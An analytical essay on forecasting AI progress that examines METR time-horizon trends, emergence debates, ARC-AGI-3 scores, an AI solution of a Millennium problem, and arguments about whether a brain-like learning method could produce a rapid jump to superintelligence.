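*Time Horizon 1.1* revised METR's measurements in January 2026, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number estimated to take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The new doubling time depended heavily on which models METR included. The last column of this table extends each rate for a year from Opus 4.5's revised horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes.

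| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 93 hours |

Part of the apparent acceleration came from the change of tasks. On the revised tasks, two versions of GPT-4 had horizons 35% and 57% shorter than before, while GPT-5's was 55% longer. Lower early points and higher later ones make the trend line steeper, even though the models are the same. METR thought the added tasks probably had a slightly different range of difficulty.

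By May 2026, these tasks too had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that test judgement, on which models did worse than people. Across old and new tasks, the doubling time was about 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

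If a working week is 40 hours, the trend in models released since 2023 gave the best forecast of the level. The long-run trend gave less than half the right answer, and the trend since 2024 gave more than double it. Doubling times are less clear, because the actual figure of 110 days is about halfway between the 131 days measured since 2023 and the 89 days measured since 2024. METR's old tasks had given 109 days since 2024, which was almost exactly right, but METR had just replaced them with tasks it considered better.

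A forecaster could have known some of this beforehand. On the old tasks, METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 129 to 211 days, which included the long-run figure of 196, so the faster rate might have been noise. On the revised tasks the interval was 107 to 161 days, so by the end of January there was good evidence that a doubling time of seven months was too long for recent models. But there was no good reason to start the trend in 2023 rather than 2024. A later start gives more weight to current methods but leaves fewer models for telling a trend from a lucky year.

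Forecasters can also average the forecasts from different windows. The geometric mean of the three forecasts is 40 hours. It is partly luck that this is so close to the actual result, but someone who averaged them would have avoided both large errors without knowing which window was best.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a time-horizon forecast that Ajeya Cotra published on 14 January 2026, two weeks before METR's revision. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of December. She thought recent progress might be faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40.

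Five weeks later, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart, with a horizon of about 12 hours. That was halfway to Cotra's median, less than two months into the year. By 5 March Cotra, who had joined METR, thought her forecast was much too conservative. Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

The first forecast now looks too low and the second too high. If the best horizon was about 40 hours in November and kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would be about 50 hours at the end of December. Her January median would then be one doubling too low, and 100 hours would be one doubling too high, unless a later model does much better. Each error is less than four months of progress. The November level also matches her original 80th percentile, so it was high but within the range she expected.

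Her experience also shows how hard it is to identify a jump from one new model. At the 131-day rate, the best horizon should have grown from 5 hours 20 minutes to about 8 hours in the two and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 therefore put it about two and a half months ahead of the trend. But the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model could have been anywhere from behind the trend to more than a year ahead of it.

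### The slope is more reliable than the levels

The interval was so wide because METR had few tasks hard enough to show what Opus 4.6 couldn't do. The tasks included 19 software problems thought to take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once, so an extra success or failure on a few of the others could change the estimate a lot.

The human times for long tasks are also mostly estimates. In the January revision, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of all 228 tasks had no usable human timing and relied on an expert's estimate.

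As METR runs out of tasks that are hard for new models, its estimates depend more on how it analyses the data. When METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026, its estimates of recent models' time horizons fell by up to 20%, while those for earlier models changed less.

ErnestScribbler (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026) tested how much errors in the human times could change METR's time horizons. METR ignores failed human attempts, but a task that many people fail is probably harder than the successful times imply. Taking failures into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's human times were all too high or all too low by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3.

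The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. Errors that affect all tasks equally don't change it at all. If every estimate of how long a task takes humans is twice what it should be, every horizon is too, so the trend line moves up without getting steeper. At the November rate, multiplying every horizon by 2.3 shifts a forecast by only a little over four months.

An error that grows with task length would change the trend's slope. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given harder tasks to better engineers, which the public data can't rule out. If so, those tasks would look too short, and long horizons would be underestimated more than short ones. The true doubling time would then be shorter than the measured one.

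A separate set of tasks gives some support for the same pattern. *weirdml time horizons* used a machine learning benchmark called WeirdML and asked language models to estimate how long each task would take a human researcher. The resulting horizons doubled every 4.8 months between June 2023 and February 2026, but their levels were very different from METR's. GPT-4's horizon was 24 minutes on WeirdML, compared with about four minutes on METR's revised tasks, and Opus 4.6's was about 38 hours, compared with 12 hours on METR's.

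The agreement may not extend to everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use their companies' models. The trend, extended with ECI scores, implied a horizon of about 27 hours at 80% success by September 2026. Naam's figure from OpenAI's data was about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter, and had grown more slowly than the trend since June.

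This comparison is rough because the 27 hours was converted from ECI scores, not measured by METR, and some of the staff's requests may have been impossible. If no one can complete one request in five, no AI will reach 80% success at any task length. Still, slower growth on real work would be a more serious problem for forecasters than a low level. A gap of 133 times is about seven doublings, which would delay a forecast by two years if both lines had the same slope, but the delay would keep growing if the line for real work rose more slowly.

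### A tenfold gain can be easy or hard

METR's curve is fitted on the assumption that every doubling of the time humans need for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data for 26 AI systems by replacing the straight line between the logarithm of human time and difficulty with a curve that could bend wherever needed to fit the results.

They found a nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Outside that range, the relationship was close to METR's assumption. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. On all twelve of their measures, the new curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than the old one, mostly because of models from around the time of GPT-4.

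The flat stretch could make a small improvement look like a jump. Tasks between 4 and 15 minutes are all about equally hard, so a slightly better model may manage most of them. Its horizon would then nearly quadruple, which would have taken about 13 months at METR's original rate. Its success rates on tasks of every length would change much less.

This is compatible with ErnestScribbler's result, because the doubling time can be robust to errors in the timings even if equal multiples of time aren't equal steps in ability. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth either. When they plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it to human time, the points matched METR's trend almost exactly after rescaling. METR's line probably tracks a real and steady improvement, even where the number of minutes is misleading.

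The tasks in this analysis lasted at most about 30 hours, but the forecasts that matter concern longer ones. Another flat stretch may begin among those longer tasks. Cotra suggests this could happen because people can usually divide a month-long project into smaller parts but can't do the same with an hour of debugging. If AI agents could divide long projects this way, a system able to handle 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of almost any length. The measured horizon would then rise sharply without a similar jump in the underlying ability. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because even planning how to divide up a six-month project might take a person two months.

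If very long tasks need something that shorter ones don't, such as remembering months of earlier decisions, horizons could also stall while ability kept rising at its old rate.

### Three curves through the same points

Even with perfect data on how long tasks take humans, forecasters would still have to choose the shape of the curve. METR chose an exponential because it fitted models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that grows faster than any exponential. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), four curves fitted the January 2026 data about equally well but led to very different forecasts.

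Suppose the horizon was 5 hours in November 2025 and 40 hours a year later, which is three doublings. An exponential curve, an accelerating curve and a flattening curve can all pass through both points. On the exponential curve, each doubling takes four months. On the accelerating curve, each takes 10% less time than the one before, so they take 4.4, 4.0 and 3.6 months. On the flattening curve, each takes 10% more, so they take 3.6, 4.0 and 4.4 months.

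| Curve | May 2026 | November 2026 | November 2027 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 13 hours | 40 hours | 850 hours | 310,000 hours |
| Exponential | 14 hours | 40 hours | 320 hours | 2,600 hours |
| Flattening | 15 hours | 40 hours | 200 hours | 750 hours |

In May 2026 the curves were no more than two hours apart, far too close for METR's measurements to distinguish them. By November 2028, they reach tasks that would take a person about four and a half months, a little over a year, and about 150 years. The small difference compounds because it changes the length of every later doubling. The accelerating curve reaches infinity in mid-2029, because the doublings become so short that infinitely many fit into a finite time. A forecaster can use such a curve without believing in an infinite horizon, but has to decide when it stops applying.

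A curve with a definite ceiling is just as hard to rule out. A logistic (S-shaped) curve looks almost exactly exponential until it is fairly close to its limit. If the limit were 500 hours, the growth rate would still be 92% of its original value when the horizon passed 40 hours. METR considers a logistic a poor choice because the data show no slowdown, and adds that tiny differences in the early data would lead to wildly different estimates of the ceiling. This sensitivity is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

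Another year of data may not show which curve is right. In November 2027 the accelerating curve would be about four times as high as the flattening one, but the top of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was twelve times the bottom. To tell the curves apart by then, METR would need many more long tasks with measured human completion times. In the meantime, a forecaster who prefers one curve needs evidence from outside the data, such as evidence that AI is speeding up its own development or that companies will soon be unable to afford larger training runs.

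## Whether capabilities jump or only appear to

Forecasters who extend measured trends expect the next model to improve on the last by about the usual amount. Those who start from human evolution, or from Steinhardt's idea that more is different, expect some abilities to appear with little warning. Both groups can be right about the same model, because an average over many tests can rise smoothly while individual abilities change suddenly.

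### The emergence debate

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and lists dozens of examples. On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then did much better at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier scores would have predicted that the larger models would fail too.

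In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo traced many of these jumps to how answers were scored. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first, so neither gives any credit for a nearly right answer.

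Suppose an answer takes L steps, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is then p^L. If an answer takes 50 steps, and the error rate per step starts at 10% and halves every year, the model's expected scores in successive years are about 0.5%, 8%, 28%, 53% and 73%. The first version would probably score zero on a test with 100 questions, so the later gains would look sudden even though the error rate per step fell steadily.

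Published results on three-digit addition fit this explanation fairly well. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) recounts that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Accuracy therefore rose by about 6 points per doubling of model size between the first two models and by about 19 between the last two. If we assume that every answer has three digits and take cube roots, accuracy per digit goes from 22% to 43% to 93%. By that measure, the gain per doubling falls mildly, from about 19 points to 13, instead of accelerating.

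Schaeffer and colleagues also tested their explanation on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family of models. The sudden gains became gradual when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. When they kept the strict scoring but asked far more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

### When the strict score is the right one

Counting wrong digits can understate an error. In an example from Berti and colleagues, a model that answers 4237 + 5487 with 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. In practice, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. A program that crashes at the last of 50 steps is no use to a customer. Someone who wants to know when AI can do a job unsupervised should therefore forecast the all-or-nothing score and watch the partial-credit score for early signs.

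The same arithmetic shows how a real jump could happen. If a model with 90% accuracy per step learned to catch and fix nine out of ten of its own mistakes, its effective accuracy would rise to 99% per step. Its success rate on the 50-step task would jump from 0.5% to 60%, and this rise in the strict score would reflect an equally sudden improvement in the model.

Some jumps are also hard to explain by chained steps. In the Word in Context test, a model makes a single choice about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about eight times as much training computation. Berti and colleagues describe 2024 experiments by Du and colleagues, who scored three models on the probability they gave to the right option, so that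 near misses earned partial credit. On several tests, performance still stayed near chance until the training loss fell below a certain value, then rose sharply.

Training the same model many times offers the best way to reconcile these results. Zhao and colleagues (2026), covered in the same survey, trained at least 200 small networks at each size, identical except for their random starting values. Near the size at which an ability appeared, some runs learned it and others failed, with few in between. The share that learned it rose gradually with size. A chart with one run per size can therefore show a sudden or smooth gain by chance.

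This may also explain why Sun and Wang (2025) found no sharp transitions when they compared thousands of public models on twelve tests. If different models jump at different sizes, their average rises smoothly. But a company usually trains its largest model only once, so an average over hypothetical runs is little help in predicting that model's capabilities.

### Predicting an ability in advance

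OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two successful forecasts. Researchers predicted GPT-4's loss by fitting the curve L = aC^b + c, where C is training computation, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. They made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at its partial results, and it was very accurate.

They also predicted a practical skill, writing short Python functions for a test called HumanEval. Here they used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation and this formula:

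−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, and α and k are constants. Taking logarithms undoes the effect of chained steps, since the logarithm of p^L is L times the logarithm of p. The researchers recorded their predictions before training finished and came close on five of six groups of problems, but GPT-4 did worse than they expected on the easiest group.

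However, they left out the 15 hardest problems, because the method needs even the smallest model to solve each problem occasionally. It can forecast how quickly a weak ability will improve, but not when a missing one will appear. Trends can also reverse. On a task called hindsight neglect, which involves judging whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 did much better.

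Multiple-choice scores are harder to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one, as *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains. If the probability of the right option rises from 30% to 34%, the model starts getting the question right if the most likely wrong option stays at 32%, but still gets it wrong if that option rises to 35%.

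More recently, researchers have looked inside networks for early signs of a new capability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) concerns induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. Before a network can do this, it develops a component that connects each token to the one just before it. Across 30 small models that differed only in their random starting values, when this component formed predicted almost perfectly which models would acquire induction sooner. The component typically formed before induction by about 15% of the training run. But in an artificial language where the component was useful for other reasons, it gave a false alarm in all ten models that were unable to learn induction. A stricter rule that required a combination of signs gave no false alarms.

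Signs like these are valuable because a model's size alone doesn't determine when it will gain an ability. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), the same ability appeared at different points in different training runs, although larger models acquired abilities earlier on average. But to use such signs, researchers must already know which ability they are waiting for and which component comes before it, and nobody knows this for the ability to automate AI research.

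### ARC-AGI: from under 1% to 100%

The ARC-AGI tests measure how well an AI handles puzzles unlike any it has seen. In ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019, the AI sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. Scores stayed below 20% for five years, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). They rose quickly in 2024, as developers tried programs that kept training while they worked on each puzzle and models that reasoned at length before answering. In July of that year, the median forecast from four people on Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) was July 2026. An AI reached 85% in December 2024, about a year and a half earlier than that. Of all the ARC results, the 2024 rise on ARC-AGI-1 looks most like a break in the trend, because scores had been nearly flat and the rise came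 with new methods.

ARC-AGI-2 used similar puzzles with harder rules. A Google model scored 84.6% on it in February 2026, eleven months after the test came out, according to the Manifold prediction market *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March, consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as how to reach it.

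The scoring method in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives little credit for partial success. To score each level, it divides the number of actions a typical successful person needs by the number the AI takes, then squares the result. Later levels count more, and unfinished ones score zero. A model that finished only the first two of five levels, taking twice as many actions as a person, would score 5%. One that finished every level but took five times as many actions, the most the test allows, would score 4%.

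The table combines scores from ARC Prize, which runs the tests, with a November figure that Mowshowitz quotes for the standard setup. In that setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup also lets it keep its private reasoning between moves and condense the record when it gets long.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not reported |
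| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the spring, ARC-AGI-3 scores showed no upward trend to extend. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18%, both lower than the best score at launch. By July, a forecaster could have drawn a trend line. The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index implies that if capability rises steadily, the log-odds of a score, ln(p / (1 − p)), rise linearly.

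A line through the March and 9 July scores gives 27% for 2 September and doesn't reach GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% until the end of October, so on the standard setup the model came about two months early. But a line through the March and 24 July scores gives 65% for 2 September, which makes the model almost exactly on time. By 9 November the first line had reached 69% and the second 96%, and the best standard score was 79%, by Claude Fable 5.2.

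The rise on the standard setup is therefore compatible with steady improvement on an unforgiving test. Still, the rise was almost impossible to foresee in the spring, and one new model in July raised the forecast for September from 27% to 65%. An article by Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, had concluded from the work of Schaeffer and colleagues, in the words of one heading, that "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". ARC-AGI-3 is a good reason to doubt this, because progress that looks smooth in hindsight can still give forecasters only a few weeks' notice.

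The adapted scores are harder to place on any trend, because a better model and a better setup arrived together. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. In log-odds, that gain equals seven or eight weeks of progress at the rate between March and 9 July. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who created the tests, considers such general settings fair, unlike setups built for the benchmark. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* shows that one such setup had reached 100% on the public games by 29 July. Those games are easier than the private ones, but some of the ability evidently existed before the standard test could detect it.

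ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls Astra a "step-function change". ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, even on games it could solve, but Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Leading models mostly either fail to work out a game or play it about as efficiently as a person. A gradual gain in understanding could therefore look abrupt, so Astra's result isn't strong evidence of a jump in capability.

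### Famous problems in mathematics

The Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, is to determine whether the equations of fluid flow can break down from a smooth start. OpenAI's agents solved it on 5 September 2026, about 88 hours after they began. Before 2026, AI had solved too few famous open problems to establish a trend, so the result can only be called early relative to what people expected.

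By that standard it was very early. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. According to Bazir, the panel's figure for 2030 was 20%. If the probability rises evenly between those years, it passes 50% around 2037 or 2038, about eleven years after the event.

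Other questions give smaller errors. In Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), the median was December 2035, nine years late, but the question also requires publication in a journal. For the next solution by anyone, with or without AI, the median on Metaculus (2021) was July 2030, four years late. Traders in Manifold's *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI* gave a 27% chance by the end of 2028, and events with a 27% chance happen often. Metaculus also had a median of 2081 for a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. Forecasters may have doubted that the equations break down at all, so the 55-year error is not a measure of surprise about AI.

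Test scores in mathematics were a better guide than these questions. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra scored her January forecasts. She notes that AI had won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad without solving the hardest problem, and that several systems got a perfect score in July 2026. By August she judged mathematics to be well ahead of her forecasts, and video and event planning to be about on track. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* then reported 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of an advanced mathematics test.

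GPT-6 Astra was on trend overall but ahead of it in mathematics. At the start of 2026, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 154, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the record had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Extended from that model's release in November 2025, the trend reaches 166 in early September 2026, which is what Astra scored. On January's figures, a score of 169, which the trend reaches more than two months later, implied only about 85% on FrontierMath's easier tiers. Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier, so in mathematics it was more than two months ahead of the overall trend, and probably much further.

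The Navier–Stokes result could also be a case of gradual progress crossing a threshold. One bad step invalidates a proof, so the 50-step arithmetic applies. Mathematicians had already made progress on the problem. Quanta Magazine describes a 2013 result suggesting that the related Euler equations can break down inside a cylinder, and later work that made a similar breakdown seem possible for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI also used a lot of compute. In a statement that Willison quotes, the company says its agents produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem. But it also says it began the effort partly because of a "step change" in its internal model, which would point to a jump in capability.

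### Which data would settle it

People use "jump" to mean smooth progress crossing a threshold, a lasting change in the rate of progress, or a true break in the trend. All-or-nothing scores can look the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires a measure that gives partial credit, such as accuracy per step or the number of levels a model completes.

If steady progress has crossed a threshold, the partial-credit measure continues its earlier trend while the all-or-nothing score rises sharply. To detect this pattern, testers must use the same setup for every model and run enough attempts to catch rare successes. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time needs about 2,000 attempts to produce ten successes.

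A change of slope takes longer to confirm, and results from several models over a year or more would be better evidence of it than one spectacular result. On ARC-AGI-3, the log-odds of the best standard score rose only about a third as fast between September and November as between 24 July and September. That counts against a lasting acceleration on that test, though two months is a short time. In mathematics, the lead over the overall trend is too recent to show whether it will keep growing.

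A true break would appear as a leap in the partial measure between neighbouring models. Companies could look for one by testing smaller versions of a new model and copies saved during its training. They could also rerun older models under the new conditions. For example, if GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80% on the private ARC-AGI-3 games with the adapted setup, most of the apparent jump in September would have come from the setup. If it scored 20%, a break in ability would be much more likely.

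For mathematics, OpenAI could give an older model the same problem and the same 130 billion tokens. It could also publish how its agents did on the other Millennium problems it gave them, including how far they got on any they didn't solve.

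## Whether a new learning method could overtake the trend

The measured trends all come from large language models, so they are weak evidence about a learning method that nobody has invented yet. The brain is proof that at least one other method is possible, however much computation it performs.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argues from this in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that AI could go from unimpressive to far beyond human level in two years or less. His argument requires that the brain's method is fairly simple, that a small group could find it, and that the result would run on modest hardware and improve quickly. Someone can accept the existence proof and still reject any of these conditions.

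### Is there a simple core?

The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes thinks the cortex is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random and learns from experience. The instructions for building it fit in a small genome. People later invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design.

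He thinks language models lack this algorithm and get most of their power from imitating human text. A person can learn to run a restaurant as they go, but he expects developers to need large numbers of restaurant records or a simulated restaurant to train a model to do it. He predicts that language models will never found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help.

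Replying to *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that a simple core of intelligence would be quick to find. He argued that a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, but researchers took many years to develop them to this point. Another commenter, who had modelled a deeper part of the brain, thought that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does and that the missing pieces are elsewhere in the brain. If so, developers could add those pieces to a language model, which might change the existing trend without replacing it.

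In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes also defends the narrower claim that a model can't pick up the ability to keep learning just by imitating people. He leaves open whether a separate program that keeps retraining the model could supply that ability. The narrower claim is easier to believe than the original premise, but it gives less reason to expect an entirely new kind of AI.

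### Could a small group find it?

Byrnes expects the discovery to come from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish openly. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered long after they become possible, but gives wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. He also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove despite a $1 million prize but which might still have an elegant proof. Ideas can stay hidden for a long time, but Cotra reports in Planned Obsolescence that in mid-2026 AI agents found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions in mathematics. That makes it harder to accept Byrnes's prediction that language models will help researchers find the next method only in the way search engines and programming tools do.

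Many improvements in AI show their value only at large scale. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That adds up to a factor of about 22,000, but the small-model experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* could account for a factor of less than 10. According to MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the gains came from changes that help more as training runs get bigger.

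Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model known for its cheap training. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. But DeepSeek-V3's most important innovations work best at scale. Someone with a single graphics card could have tested many of the best ideas in recent AI and thought them minor. A brain-like method might be an exception, but the history of language models gives no reason to expect that.

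### How much computation would it need?

Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train an AI of human ability from scratch. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computation language models used in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22 FLOP. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips for a couple of weeks. At 10^15 FLOP per second each, those chips would perform about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, so his figures roughly agree.

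Here the argument does depend on how much computation the brain performs. An 18-year-old has lived for about 5.7 × 10^8 seconds, so 2 × 10^22 FLOP works out to only 3.5 × 10^13 FLOP per second. That is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range and about 30 times less than the 10^15 he thought was probably enough. Even at 10^15, a thousand chips could perform 18 years of brain computation in under a week. So Byrnes could still be right that many companies could afford the training, even if he is wrong about the graphics card.

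A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* put a human lifetime's worth of computation at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and estimated that this much cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. The commenter thought these prices alone shouldn't raise the chance of human-level AI within ten years above about 25%. Large companies have been able to afford training runs of this size for years, so the lack of a good enough idea must have mattered more than the price, though cheaper runs do let more people try out their ideas.

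### What a child learns from less data

The most visible difference between people and AI is sample efficiency, the amount of data or experience a learner needs to reach a given skill. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times the human figure.

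Patel points out that size can't close the gap under the usual scaling laws, although larger models learn more from each token and the brain has far more connections than any current model has parameters. In DeepMind's formula for loss, if developers divide computation optimally between parameters and data, the parameter term is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the data term. Unlimited parameters would remove the parameter term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without changing the loss. That would cut the data needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

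Much of the remaining gap may come from what people know before they start a task. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) describes an experiment by Dubey and colleagues in which people finished a simple video game in under two minutes, but took over 20 minutes when the researchers disguised objects such as ladders and monsters. The essay also estimates that a 12-year-old's eyes have delivered about 15 times as much information as a leading text collection contains.

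Patel and Byrnes both reply that people who are blind from birth are just as intelligent, so the visual data is probably not the explanation. Evolution also could not have stored a trained network in the genome, which has room for less than a gigabyte. The disguised game is better evidence because it shows that comparing an experienced person with an untrained network exaggerates the difference in how they learn, though it doesn't show by how much.

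Cotra's comparison in Planned Obsolescence supports the opposite conclusion to Patel's. In June 2026, Anthropic's Fable finished the game *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which she thought was close to what a typical ten-year-old would need. She argued that the fairest way to compare them is by the computation each used to learn the game. She put the child's brain at about 10^15 FLOP per second and a leading model at about 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. On those figures, the model uses less computation than the child unless it processes more than 2,500 tokens a second, so she judged it significantly more efficient.

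Her comparison covers only learning during play. A ten-year-old's brain has performed about 3 × 10^23 FLOP since birth, while GPT-4's training took more than 60 times as much, and newer models take more. The model had also probably read about *Pokémon*, which is a famous old game. In *Slay the Spire*, agents using software built for the game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty but none of 21 at a slightly higher one. That is well below the level of a top player with 50 hours of practice. So a trained model can learn within a game with little compute, but this doesn't show that its training as a whole was efficient.

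The amount of computation a more data-efficient method would need also matters. EfficientZero V2, an AI that builds an internal model of a game and plans with it, beat the human baseline on the median Atari game after about two hours of play. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* notes that methods like this usually save data by using more computation on each experience, and estimates that training human-level AI would take at least a thousand times the computation a consumer graphics card can provide. Byrnes, whose estimate is lower, replied that his figure rests mainly on estimates of the brain's computation. Humans' ability to learn from less data is therefore good evidence that current AI is missing something, but poor evidence that the missing thing would need little computation.

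### How short could the passage be?

Byrnes expects at most 30 person-years of work between the first impressive version of the new method and superintelligence, while *AI 2027* puts the figure in the millions. Language models became useful early because they could copy human knowledge. A method that has to work things out for itself would do little that impressed people until developers had solved most of its problems. They could then make it bigger and faster and run many copies, so it might pass human ability within a single training run, even without AI improving itself.

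Greenblatt expects developers to find weaker versions of a new method first and combine them with language models, which would spread out the gains. He also notes that chess and Go programs took years to pass through the human range. He estimated from the results of AlphaZero, which taught itself such games, that going from a skilled human level to far beyond the best player takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. If training computation grows fivefold a year, that increase would take two to three and a half years.

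But those years are needed only if the first version uses nearly all the computation available. If it ran on ten chips, a company with 3,000 could give it 300 times as much computation the same day. Greenblatt thinks the first useful version might need a thousand times the computation of a human lifetime. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, closing that gap would take about six years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the recent improvement at 16 to 60 times a year, which would close the gap in about two years. The length of the transition therefore depends mostly on how efficient the first working version is, which no one can measure yet.

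In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes argues that developers quickly get close to the limit of any given method. He thinks better learning algorithms have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, apart from the transformer and one correction to how developers balanced model size and data. A commenter objected that training models to reason should count too, since it lets a small model match a much larger one. Byrnes doesn't consider the history of language models strong evidence about a different method.

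### New ideas have usually bent the trend

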